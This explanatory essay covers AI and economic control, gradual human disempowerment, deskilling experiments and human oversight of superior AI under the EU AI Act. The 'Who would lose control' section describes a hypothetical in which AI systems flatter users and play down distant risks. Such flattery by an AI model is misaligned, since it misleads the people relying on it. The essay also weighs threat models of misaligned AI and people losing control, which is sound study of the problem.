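These models take the boss's right to decide as given. Grossman, Hart and Moore explained where such a right comes from, starting from the fact that no contract covers everything. For example, a hospital's contract with an AI company may set the price and the response time but leave open what happens when a new disease appears. The owner of an asset decides whatever the contracts leave open, a right economists call residual control. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* treats these rights like any other good. Sometimes it is most efficient for one owner to hold them all, and sometimes for several owners to share them.

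Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, point out that a firm's owner can dismiss some of its workers and keep the others, while a customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Most organisations that use AI are customers in this sense. A hospital that rents a diagnostic model can cancel the contract, but it can't keep the model and replace the people who decide how to train it. The better the model is than the hospital's own doctors, the more the hospital loses by cancelling, and it loses even more if the doctors have lost their skill in the meantime.

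Technology can change who ought to own an asset. A VoxEU article on Hart's work gives the example of a lorry with an on-board computer. Without the computer, the driver's behaviour depends partly on whether he owns the lorry. The computer removes that dependence, so only the trucking firm's choices still depend on ownership, and the theory implies that the firm should own the lorry.

### Moving know-how to headquarters

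Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, extend this reasoning from lorries to knowledge. Their title refers to a 1945 essay by the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central planner could run an economy well because much of the knowledge required is local, short-lived or hard to put into words. In one of their examples, a café chain has a headquarters and two local managers. A manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify that effort. How hard she tries depends on the share of the profit she expects to negotiate with headquarters later, which depends partly on what she could earn alone if the talks failed.

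As long as the knowledge stays in the manager's head, she should own the café, which is Hayek's conclusion restated in terms of ownership. Headquarters can't make good use of the ovens without her, so owning them gives it no extra reason to invest. If she owns them, she can still use them if her deal with headquarters ends, so she tries harder.

AI undermines it by making the knowledge transferable. Sales data and records of what experienced staff do can turn much of what the manager knows into a model that headquarters owns and can copy to every branch. What remains is the advantage of running the cafés together. Central ownership is sure to produce more in total if

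λ > 1 + 3 × *a*

where λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return to a manager's effort, and *a* is the share of the uncoordinated return that she could get on her own. If she could get 20% of it, coordination must raise the return by more than 60%. If she could get nothing without headquarters, any gain from coordination is enough.

AI also lets headquarters keep track of more branches. Take a chain of 100 cafés, again with *a* at 0.2. If headquarters can process information from only 20 of them, coordination has to multiply the return to effort about sixfold before central ownership is sure to win. If AI lets it process all 100, a factor of about 1.2 is enough.

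These conditions concern total output and don't determine who receives it. Once headquarters has copied a café manager's knowledge, she has less to bargain with, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig conclude that people in her position may lose influence and a reason to learn. The codifier's curse that Catalini and colleagues describe, in which experts train their own replacements, has the same effect. But the café manager's loss depends on who owns the copy. If she owned the model of her customers' tastes, she could rent it to headquarters or take it to a competitor.

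There is some evidence that computers can move decisions in this way. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, which cookies to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder said that the manager's job was to "execute the plan – not to plan". This is only one example of the mechanism. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also note that the four largest firms' share of American retail has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. That is weaker evidence, because the trend began long before modern AI and a large firm can still leave its managers plenty of discretion.

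Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, objects that knowledge can also flow outwards, from headquarters to local managers. In a franchise, much of the know-how about marketing and supply chains is at headquarters, while local managers follow a manual. An AI that forecasts demand as well as headquarters does might let a café owner leave the chain. He expects the technology to spread fast, and cites a survey in which 40% of American adults under 65 used generative AI by late 2024. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that know-how may move outwards, but expect central control to be more efficient where branches depend heavily on one another.

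The café owner who leaves the chain still needs an AI supplier. Goldfarb recognises this, and his case for decentralisation depends on several models continuing to compete, perhaps including open ones that anybody can run. If one supplier dominated, she would depend on it as she had depended on the chain's headquarters. Kasy, an economist, argues that the people who control data, computing power, expertise and energy determine what AI systems aim for. He thinks the real conflict is between groups of people rather than between humans and machines.

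### Gradual disempowerment

Every model so far has a person in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people as a whole could permanently lose influence even if no machine ever tries to seize power. They start by claiming that economies and governments serve people fairly well today, although nothing guarantees that they will. One reason they do is that people steer them deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Another is that these institutions need people, which they think matters at least as much, although it is easy to overlook because it has always been true.

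In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. Firms have to pay workers, whose wages buy what firms sell. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this reliance on citizens helped make states more responsive to them.

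The next step in the argument is that AI removes the need for human work. Even if nobody wants the final outcome, firms that insist on slow human oversight lose business to firms that don't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. People also stop training for work they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to do without.

Suppose the economy grows tenfold while labour's share of income falls from 60% to 10%. Workers would together earn about two-thirds more than before, but their spending would influence a much smaller part of what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and warn that rising prosperity could hide it. Absolute disempowerment would follow if machines outbid people for land and energy, making even necessities unaffordable.

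Voters would lose influence less directly. Elections might continue, but politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and what existing law means. A government that was funded by taxes on AI companies and had automated its police could ignore the public with few consequences. Rentier states are the closest existing comparison, since they get their income largely from oil or similar sources and depend less on taxing their citizens.

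Kulveit and colleagues argue that when a healthy institution tries to correct a failing one, it often just moves the problem. If the state taxes AI profits and pays everybody an income, citizens escape poverty but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies can also spend their profits on lobbying, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Where markets or governments already reward harmful behaviour, machines may do it more effectively than people.

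Most of the argument depends on the claim that people's influence comes from their labour, and the evidence for that claim is mixed. Oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides their income. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners produce little for the market, yet politicians court them because they vote. But Norway still taxes wages, and pensioners live among people who work. Every country so far has needed most of its people, so neither case shows how a government would treat citizens whose work it didn't need at all.

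### Who would lose control

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of self-described rough notes, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everybody would. If machines earn no wages, the income that once went to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If machines did earn wages, competition might push their pay down to the cost of running them, because they are so easy to copy, and governments could tax whatever was left. Competition doesn't require machines to own anything either, since an owner can let an AI run her business unsupervised and keep the profit.

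The same applies to governments. A few dozen people lead the dominant states and AI companies, and the notes ask how such people would come to lose control. They would have truthful and very capable AI advisers to warn them, and there would be few enough of them to reach an agreement. The notes therefore treat extreme concentration of power as the more likely danger. They guess that everybody losing power is about ten times less likely than either such concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI, if developers have made AI safe in the technical sense. (Misaligned AI has aims that differ from those of the people it is meant to serve.)

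Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They cite an essay by Beren Millidge on England's landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution with most of the advantages and still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. The example shows that owning the most valuable assets today doesn't guarantee a group's position later. But the entrepreneurs were also human, so the example is better evidence that one elite can replace another than that humanity could lose control.

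Aghion and Tirole's model provides a better argument against the notes. An owner can have legal title to everything and still approve whatever her machines propose. The notes treat this as little cause for concern because well-aligned machines would propose good things, and even suggest that refusing to hand decisions to such machines could be a grave mistake. In the model's terms, they assume that α is close to one and stays there when nobody is well enough informed to check. Their conclusions depend largely on that assumption, as the notes repeatedly acknowledge.

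The notes also include an attempt at the strongest opposing case, in which about 20 leading AI companies compete across several rival blocs. Customers prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies supply them. People who distrust these systems use them less and start fewer businesses, so their share of the economy shrinks. People steadily give up control even though no machine seeks power. The notes describe this case as more convincing than their author had expected, but still far less worrying than a deliberate seizure of power.

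Even perfect alignment would not solve the problem for most people, because a machine can serve its owner perfectly and do nothing for anybody else. The two futures look much alike to a person without shares or office, who can't withhold labour that nobody needs and whose vote may count for little. But the proposed remedies differ. Kulveit and colleagues suggest restricting AI ownership of assets, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and taxing AI revenues, although they regard limits on AI influence mostly as stopgaps. The notes instead propose giving everyone an AI that represents their political interests. They also argue that society can wait, because a gradual problem leaves time to study it and respond with help from better AI. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, waiting is risky because people would meanwhile be losing the economic and political means to respond.

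### What would tell the theories apart

Several of these theories predict that ordinary people will decide less, so finding that they do would not favour any one of them. Aghion and Tirole's theory also predicts that reviewers who get more time with the same machine, under the same rules, should overrule it more often when its objectives differ from their interests. Making the machine's decisions easier to reverse should have a similar effect. A theory in which only ownership matters predicts neither change.

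Only Athey and colleagues predict that some firms will deliberately use a weaker machine than they could have. Their model also implies that people who put in less effort when a good system arrives will work as hard and as well as before as soon as it is removed. If they try just as hard as before but do worse, they have lost skill, which the model leaves out.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's theory implies that chains will grow relative to independent firms and that branch managers will lose discretion, especially in trades where branches depend on one another. Goldfarb's argument implies that more people will be able to run a business alone, provided AI stays cheap and its suppliers compete. Counts of independent firms by industry would help test both, if they also recorded who supplies the AI.

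Kulveit and colleagues predict that governments will respond less to voters as they rely less on voters' work, even where election law stays the same and every AI system follows its instructions. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that this could happen but expects owners and leaders to keep control, so evidence about whether they do would distinguish the two views. For example, the head of an AI company would still have control if she could order a profitable system shut down and have her staff obey, but she would have lost it, like the voters, if customers, creditors and the government depended on the system so heavily that she couldn't shut it down.

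## Experiments that give people AI and then take it away

Athey and colleagues' lorry driver can concentrate again as soon as somebody switches the automatic system off. Experiments can check whether real people do the same. Researchers randomly choose which participants practise a task with an AI assistant, then test everybody without it. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in every other way, so a clear difference in their test results is probably an effect of practising with AI.

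Scores from the practice phase don't show how skilled a person is, because they measure the person and the machine together. A pupil who copies a correct answer from a chatbot gets the same mark as one who works it out. Practice scores and skill differed sharply when Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested nearly 1,000 pupils for *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, the experiment covered about fifty classes at a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023, over four 90-minute sessions. Some classes practised mathematics with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which gave teacher-designed hints instead of full solutions. The rest used textbooks and notes.

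Practice grades were 48% higher with GPT Base than without AI, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. When the pupils later took an exam without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. If pupils who had never had AI averaged 30 marks out of 100, for example, the GPT Base group would average about 25. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its advantage in practice didn't carry over to the exam. Practice grades alone would therefore have made both tools look very successful.

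The pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, even the high achievers, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine. People who believe they have learned something have little reason to practise it again. The size of the effect is less certain than a sample of nearly 1,000 suggests, because Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to each tool, and pupils in one class share a teacher and a timetable.

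### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three shorter experiments with 1,222 adults in the United States. In two of them, participants solved fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. In the third, they answered reading questions from practice material for a college entrance test. The AI groups had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already supplied with every problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After roughly ten minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning, and everybody was given three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for a wrong answer, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that somebody had stopped trying.

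| Unaided test | Solved, after practice with AI | Solved, after practice without AI | Skipped, after practice with AI | Skipped, after practice without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment (305 people) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment (585 people) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading (168 people) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, to exclude people who couldn't do fractions at all. But people with the assistant could pass this check by copying its answers. The check removed 43 of the 163 people in the group without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so the comparison group lost its weakest members. In the second experiment, the researchers decided whom to drop using a short test that everyone took before anyone had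 access to the AI. The gap in problems solved was six percentage points, down from 17 in the first experiment, and the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

A six-point gap is still notable after such a short exposure. People are unlikely to forget how to subtract fractions in ten minutes, so the AI group had probably missed useful practice or was less willing to make an effort. Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen a machine answer in seconds, working alone feels slower and harder. They also suggest that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Their experiments didn't test either explanation.

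The results suggest that the driver in Athey and colleagues' model may not start making an effort again immediately. But the participants had little reason to try hard, since they received the same few dollars whatever they answered, whereas the driver could lose his job or his life. Liu and colleagues also tested people straight after removing the AI, so their results don't show whether the effect lasts even an hour.

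### Learning less about something new

Professional programmers had a similar problem when they used AI to work with an unfamiliar tool. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 of them to complete two tasks with Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. All of them regularly programmed in Python, but none had used Trio. In one task, they had to write a timer that printed each passing second while other parts of the program kept running. Everyone had instructions, web search and up to 35 minutes. Half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

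The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper gives a difference of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group also saved almost no time, averaging about 23 minutes compared with about 25 for the other group, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people spent as long as 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The AI did help people finish, though, since everyone who had it completed the second task, while four of the 26 people without it ran out of time.

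The gap was widest on questions about debugging, which means finding and fixing errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI had made more errors themselves. The typical participant ran into three errors without AI and one with it. Some of these errors involved the ideas that make Trio difficult. For example, a warning appears when a programmer calls a routine but doesn't tell the program to wait for it, and having to get rid of the warning teaches her what the waiting is for. A person who supervises an AI programmer also needs debugging skills, because she has to see that code is wrong and work out why. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, so the debugging result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

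Shen and Tamkin's early trial runs also show how hard it has become to find people who will work without AI. In the first, 35% of participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After a stricter warning, about a quarter still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Liu and colleagues only asked their comparison group not to use AI. If some of that group used it anyway during practice, the true effect of practising with AI may be larger than the measured one.

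### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Shen and Tamkin watched the recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it check and fix their code again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
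| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then questioned it about the code | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The people who asked only about concepts scored about as well as those without AI and finished slightly faster. Those who had the assistant fix errors were the slowest, taking longer even than people without AI, and learned the least. But the best score in the table comes from only two people, and everybody chose their own way of working, so better programmers may simply have asked better questions. As *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes, Shen and Tamkin's data support a causal claim about the average effect of AI, but only a descriptive comparison between patterns of use.

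In Liu and colleagues' second fractions experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. The answer-seekers also skipped 13% of the problems, against 5% for those who had asked for hints. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, against 77% in the comparison group. AI can hardly explain that gap, since both groups had practised with little or no AI. They had also done about equally well on the short test beforehand, so the 37 were probably keener or more able in some way that its three easy questions didn't pick up. A similar hidden difference could account for some of the answer-seekers' poor results, which weakens the evidence that asking for answers caused them.

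Bastani and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning classes to the tutor or the plain chatbot, so their experiment is the best evidence here that the kind of help matters. It also suggests that the choice doesn't have to be left to learners, since a school or an employer can pick a tool that gives hints, although a pupil with a phone can still get the answer elsewhere.

### Recordings of the brain

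*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, has influenced this debate far more than its evidence warrants. The researchers used electroencephalography (EEG) to record electrical activity through the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to *PAUSE* (2026), ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Kosmyna and colleagues called the reduced engagement "cognitive debt" and reported that it lingered when people later wrote without the tool.

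*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) reports that only 18 people, a third of the original sample, remained for the last session. The claim about lingering effects rests on those 18, who may also differ from the people who didn't come back.

The larger difficulty is that connectivity doesn't measure how well a person can write or reason. In EEG research, it is a statistical measure of how closely the signals from different places on the scalp move together. It can show that two activities engage the brain differently, as one would expect when one person composes sentences and another reads them from a screen. Connectivity may be lower because someone is making less effort, so a lower reading doesn't show that she has lost the ability to make more. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, also argue for a more conservative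 reading of the results.

Poor recall is more relevant to understanding, because people who can't remember their own argument will find it hard to defend or correct. But a machine had helped to write the text that participants struggled to recall, so the result doesn't show that their memory got worse. We would also expect a manager to remember a speech less well than the assistant who drafted it.

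### When people learn more with AI

In some experiments, AI leaves people no better or worse once it is gone. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's work on tasks such as welcoming emails and performance reviews, but the improvement disappeared when they did the next task alone. Wiles and colleagues, who compared AI to an exoskeleton, found that it let consultants without technical training do data science, but only while they had access to it.

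Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a benefit that remained a week after students lost access to AI. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay of about 500 words on the topic. Students could use AI in only half of the supervised laboratory rooms. In a test without AI straight afterwards, students from the AI rooms scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later, again without AI, they scored 5.1 points higher and wrote clearer and more relevant essays.

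The gain of 6.7 points is modest, equal to about a third of a question on the first test, which had only five. But only 68% of the students who could use AI did so. If access made no difference to those who didn't use it, the average gain among users was about 10 points. AI access also led more students to break the rules during the first test, though Contractor and Reyes estimate that this explains at most a modest part of the gain. Stronger students tended to benefit more, so AI may widen the gap between them and weaker students.

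Total learning time stayed the same in this experiment, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues assume that good advice makes people study less. Students with AI spent 12% less time on writing and 10% more on reading and searching, and they enjoyed the work more. Most of them used AI to explain concepts. Those who had it do the work for them produced better essays on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later.

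AI can also teach people without chatting to them. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems, some with help that ChatGPT had written beforehand. Scores rose by 17% for people who got this help and by 1.85% for people who got none. The difference between ChatGPT's help and human tutors' help was not statistically significant.

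Differences in incentives and subject matter may explain why AI helped Contractor and Reyes's students but harmed Shen and Tamkin's programmers. The students knew they would have to show what they had learned, and their payment depended on how well they did. The programmers were told to finish as fast as they could for a fixed fee. An explanation may be enough to teach somebody how carbon capture works, whereas debugging takes practice. Neither difference accounts for every case. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used ChatGPT for coursework did worse afterwards, and the effect lasted. A trial could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same tool and task, and paying only half of them for their later unaided score. The results would also help employers decide whether to reward speed or learning.

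### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

The assistants in these experiments mostly helped with tasks that many people already know how to do. Learning from a machine that is better than every human is harder, because no human teacher can explain its methods. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried this in chess with AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any person.

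AlphaZero can't describe its ideas in words, so the researchers had to dig them out. When the program analyses a position, its neural network turns the board into a long list of numbers. Schut and colleagues took the lists for a line of play that AlphaZero preferred (*z*⁺) and for a line that it had considered and rejected (*z*⁻). They then looked for a set of weights, *v*, that gave the preferred line a higher score at each step:

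*v* · *z*⁺ > *v* · *z*⁻

The researchers chose weights that were mostly zero so that each set would capture one fairly simple idea. They kept an idea only if it contained information that was present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human games, and if another AI program could learn it from examples. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each remaining idea and turned them into puzzles.

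Four of the world's best chess players took part, including Vladimir Kramnik and Dommaraju Gukesh. Each first solved puzzles alone, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of them, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacked with a bishop only to lure a black pawn forward, then moved the bishop back to a quieter square. One grandmaster, working alone, had moved the bishop to the quieter square immediately. In one continuation, the displaced pawn weakens Black's king so much that White can safely give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster could explain why the detour was clever. The same player had solved none of the first four puzzles on that idea, but then solved two of the four new ones.

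All four players improved, according to the scores in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). The percentages imply that together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. One went from none of 12 to five, while another went from six of 16 to only seven. No comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without the lesson, so the second set may just have been easier. Only AlphaZero's move counted as correct, which may have hidden some learning, since players sometimes mentioned that move and then chose another. One player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but missed it afterwards in a new puzzle on the same idea.

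Even with these weaknesses, the study is a useful example of people partly understanding a machine that is better than they are. The players could explain some of AlphaZero's moves and use its ideas in new positions, which is most of what understanding means here. But the researchers had kept only ideas that another program could learn, so the players never saw the ones that might have been impossible to teach. Some of AlphaZero's strength also comes from examining far more positions than a person can, so a grandmaster who has learned a few of its ideas would still lose to it.

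The work also required several researchers, access to the program's internals and four exceptional students. Such work is easier in chess than in science or economics, because in chess people can check quickly and with little effort whether a move was good.

### How far the results reach

Most of these experiments lasted between ten minutes and an hour. Among the main trials that found harm, Bastani and colleagues' trial had the longest exposure to AI, at four sessions. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a statistical summary of studies on university students, found no reliable difference between shorter and longer uses of AI. That is mildly reassuring, but university courses are short compared with a career.

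The participants were also mostly beginners at what they were learning. Even Shen and Tamkin's experienced programmers were new to Trio, and the AI users among them scored lower at every level of experience. So the experiments provide much more evidence about never-skilling (failing to learn a skill) than about deskilling (losing one). A Polish study of doctors performing colonoscopies offers some field evidence on deskilling.

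There is very little evidence on how well people recover their skills after losing access to AI. Bastani and colleagues' study of pupils, Liu and colleagues' study of adults and Shen and Tamkin's study of programmers didn't retest people after a period of practice without AI. If the programmers who used AI needed only another half hour with Trio to catch up, their employer could easily give them that time, and the loss would matter only if they never got it. If they needed weeks, or had stopped wanting to work through errors themselves, the problem would be much more serious. An experiment could measure recovery by letting both the group that had used AI and the group that hadn't practise without it until their scores were equal, and recording how long that took.

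The tools are also changing. The programmers used a chat assistant, so they had to think about what to ask it. Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less from AI agents, which need fewer instructions. That seems likely, but they didn't test an agent. An agent that works alone for an hour might also give a person time to study the result, if someone pays her for that time.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) argues that nobody yet knows whether AI is reducing people's skills across the population. Records of everyday AI use cover millions of people but don't show what they can do without it, and experiments that test this cover only small groups. Fan proposes linking people's usage records, with their consent, to regular tests without AI, while randomly varying whether the AI gives them answers, hints, feedback or an assessment of their work. The companies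 that sell the AI hold most of those records, so a study on that scale would need their cooperation.

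## Experiments on people judging a better machine

The pupils and programmers in those experiments took the test without their assistant. At work, people usually keep the assistant and have to judge what it proposes. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act depends on people being able to do this with "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help diagnose patients. The official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to "disregard, override or reverse" that output, stop the system, and stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much.

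These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes, but the EU has postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and lending, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

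Article 14 gives people the power to overrule a machine but sets no standard for how often they should be right when they do. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing can't easily deal with such a requirement. An inspector can confirm that a stop button works, but it takes an experiment to find out whether people press it at the right moment.

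### When overruling helps

Take a yes-or-no decision that a machine gets right with probability *p*. A reviewer catches a share *d* of its errors, and since there are only two options, overruling an error gives the right answer. She also wrongly overrules a share *f* of its correct answers. Together they are right with probability

*p* × (1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *d*

As an illustration, suppose she catches 40% of errors and wrongly overrules 5% of correct answers, whichever machine she reviews.

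| Machine's accuracy | Errors she corrects, per 1,000 decisions | Correct answers she spoils, per 1,000 decisions | Accuracy after her review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 120 | 35 | 78.5% |
| 95% | 20 | about 48 | about 92% |
| 99% | 4 | about 50 | about 94% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but as the machine improves, she has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. Her review helps only if *d* ÷ *f* is greater than *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). With these values, it stops helping once the machine is about 89% accurate. To improve on a machine that is 95% accurate, a reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one.

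If a reviewer always replaced the machine's answer with her own, the final answers would be only as accurate as hers. A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine can therefore help only by choosing well when to step in.

The table counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. Reviewing the 95% machine would still be worthwhile if the errors she caught were, on average, more than about 2.4 times as harmful as the ones she introduced. Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights rather than to raise average accuracy, so its defenders can say that review exists for the most harmful errors. But that defence holds only if reviewers are good at catching those errors.

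### Teams that do worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the human-AI teams, a person saw the AI's advice and then made the final decision, much as Article 14 envisages.

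The teams scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people working alone. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and researchers use it to compare results from different tests.) But they scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That figure is an average: teams scored 0.46 higher than people alone where people were better than the AI, but 0.54 lower than the AI alone where the AI was better.

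The comparison is a little unfair to the teams, because the better of two scores is sometimes better by luck. Luck matters most when the person and the AI are about equally good, so it can hardly explain the whole loss of 0.54.

One of the pooled experiments shows the difference clearly because it used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. The formula implies that people classifying birds corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and that people judging reviews spoiled more than 5% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves,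 though their data don't test this directly.

Most of that AI was an older kind that outputs a label or a number. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, which writes text or makes images, and found a similar pattern in 420 papers, nearly all of them new. Teams of people and AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone and 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Only 54 of the experiments had tested the AI alone, so the second figure is less certain. The gain over people alone was largest where the AI was better than the people. A manager who compares her staff with and without AI will therefore usually see an improvement, and may never learn that the AI would have done better alone.

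AI agents also did most of this review, so it is an example of the problem it studies. They searched 15,495 records, selected the papers and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and an AI from a different company checked 30 more. The second AI found no errors in the averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its sample. This is reassuring, but if 5% of the papers contained such an error, a sample of 30 would still include none of them about one time in five.

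### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied how reviewers' reasoning goes wrong, which pooled results don't explain. They had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. For some cases the radiologists also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of disease, for some the patient's clinical history, and for some both. The AI's estimate was based only on the X-ray. Most of the conditions being assessed have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with a panel of five experienced chest radiologists.

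The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but showing them its estimates didn't improve their average accuracy. Showing them the clinical history brought their assessments 4% closer to the panel's verdict. Participants did use the AI's estimates, moving their own about 18% closer to them. This improved their accuracy when the AI's estimates indicated with high confidence that a disease was absent, but reduced it when those estimates were uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

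Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The first is that radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight. In the model that fits their behaviour best,

log odds after advice = 0.88 × log odds before advice + 0.26 × strength of the AI's evidence

where the odds are the chance that the disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent. With two independent pieces of evidence, both weights should be 1. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI then gives a reading that is four times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should now say 50%. With the estimated weights, she says about 30%.

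That mistake alone would only have made the advice less useful, because a small step in the right direction is still an improvement. But radiologists also made a second mistake, which can make advice harmful. They treated the AI's estimate as independent evidence, even though both had looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious. The AI reports a 30% chance of disease, which is higher than usual, so she becomes more worried. But the AI's estimate is based on the same shadow and may be lower than her own, in which case she should have become less worried. The researchers estimated that the AI's evidence pointed the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments if a radiologist treated it as independent.

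Paying radiologists for accuracy made no significant difference. The researchers also found no sign that diagnostic quality depended on whether participants worked first with or without AI, though having them record their own view first is a natural remedy to try. They calculated that each case should usually go to either the AI or a radiologist alone, and rarely to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate. If missing a disease is harmful enough, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without the AI.

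These results come from an image classifier published in 2019, and people might make different mistakes with a modern system that can discuss a case. The radiologists also had little time to learn how the AI behaves, since they studied only 50 examples beforehand, far fewer than they would see in years of using it. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that many more cases should go to radiologists working with AI if the radiologists could learn to combine the evidence correctly.

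### Managers who were warned about discrimination

Accuracy is one reason to have a person in charge, but the AI Act also relies on overseers to protect people's rights. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair.

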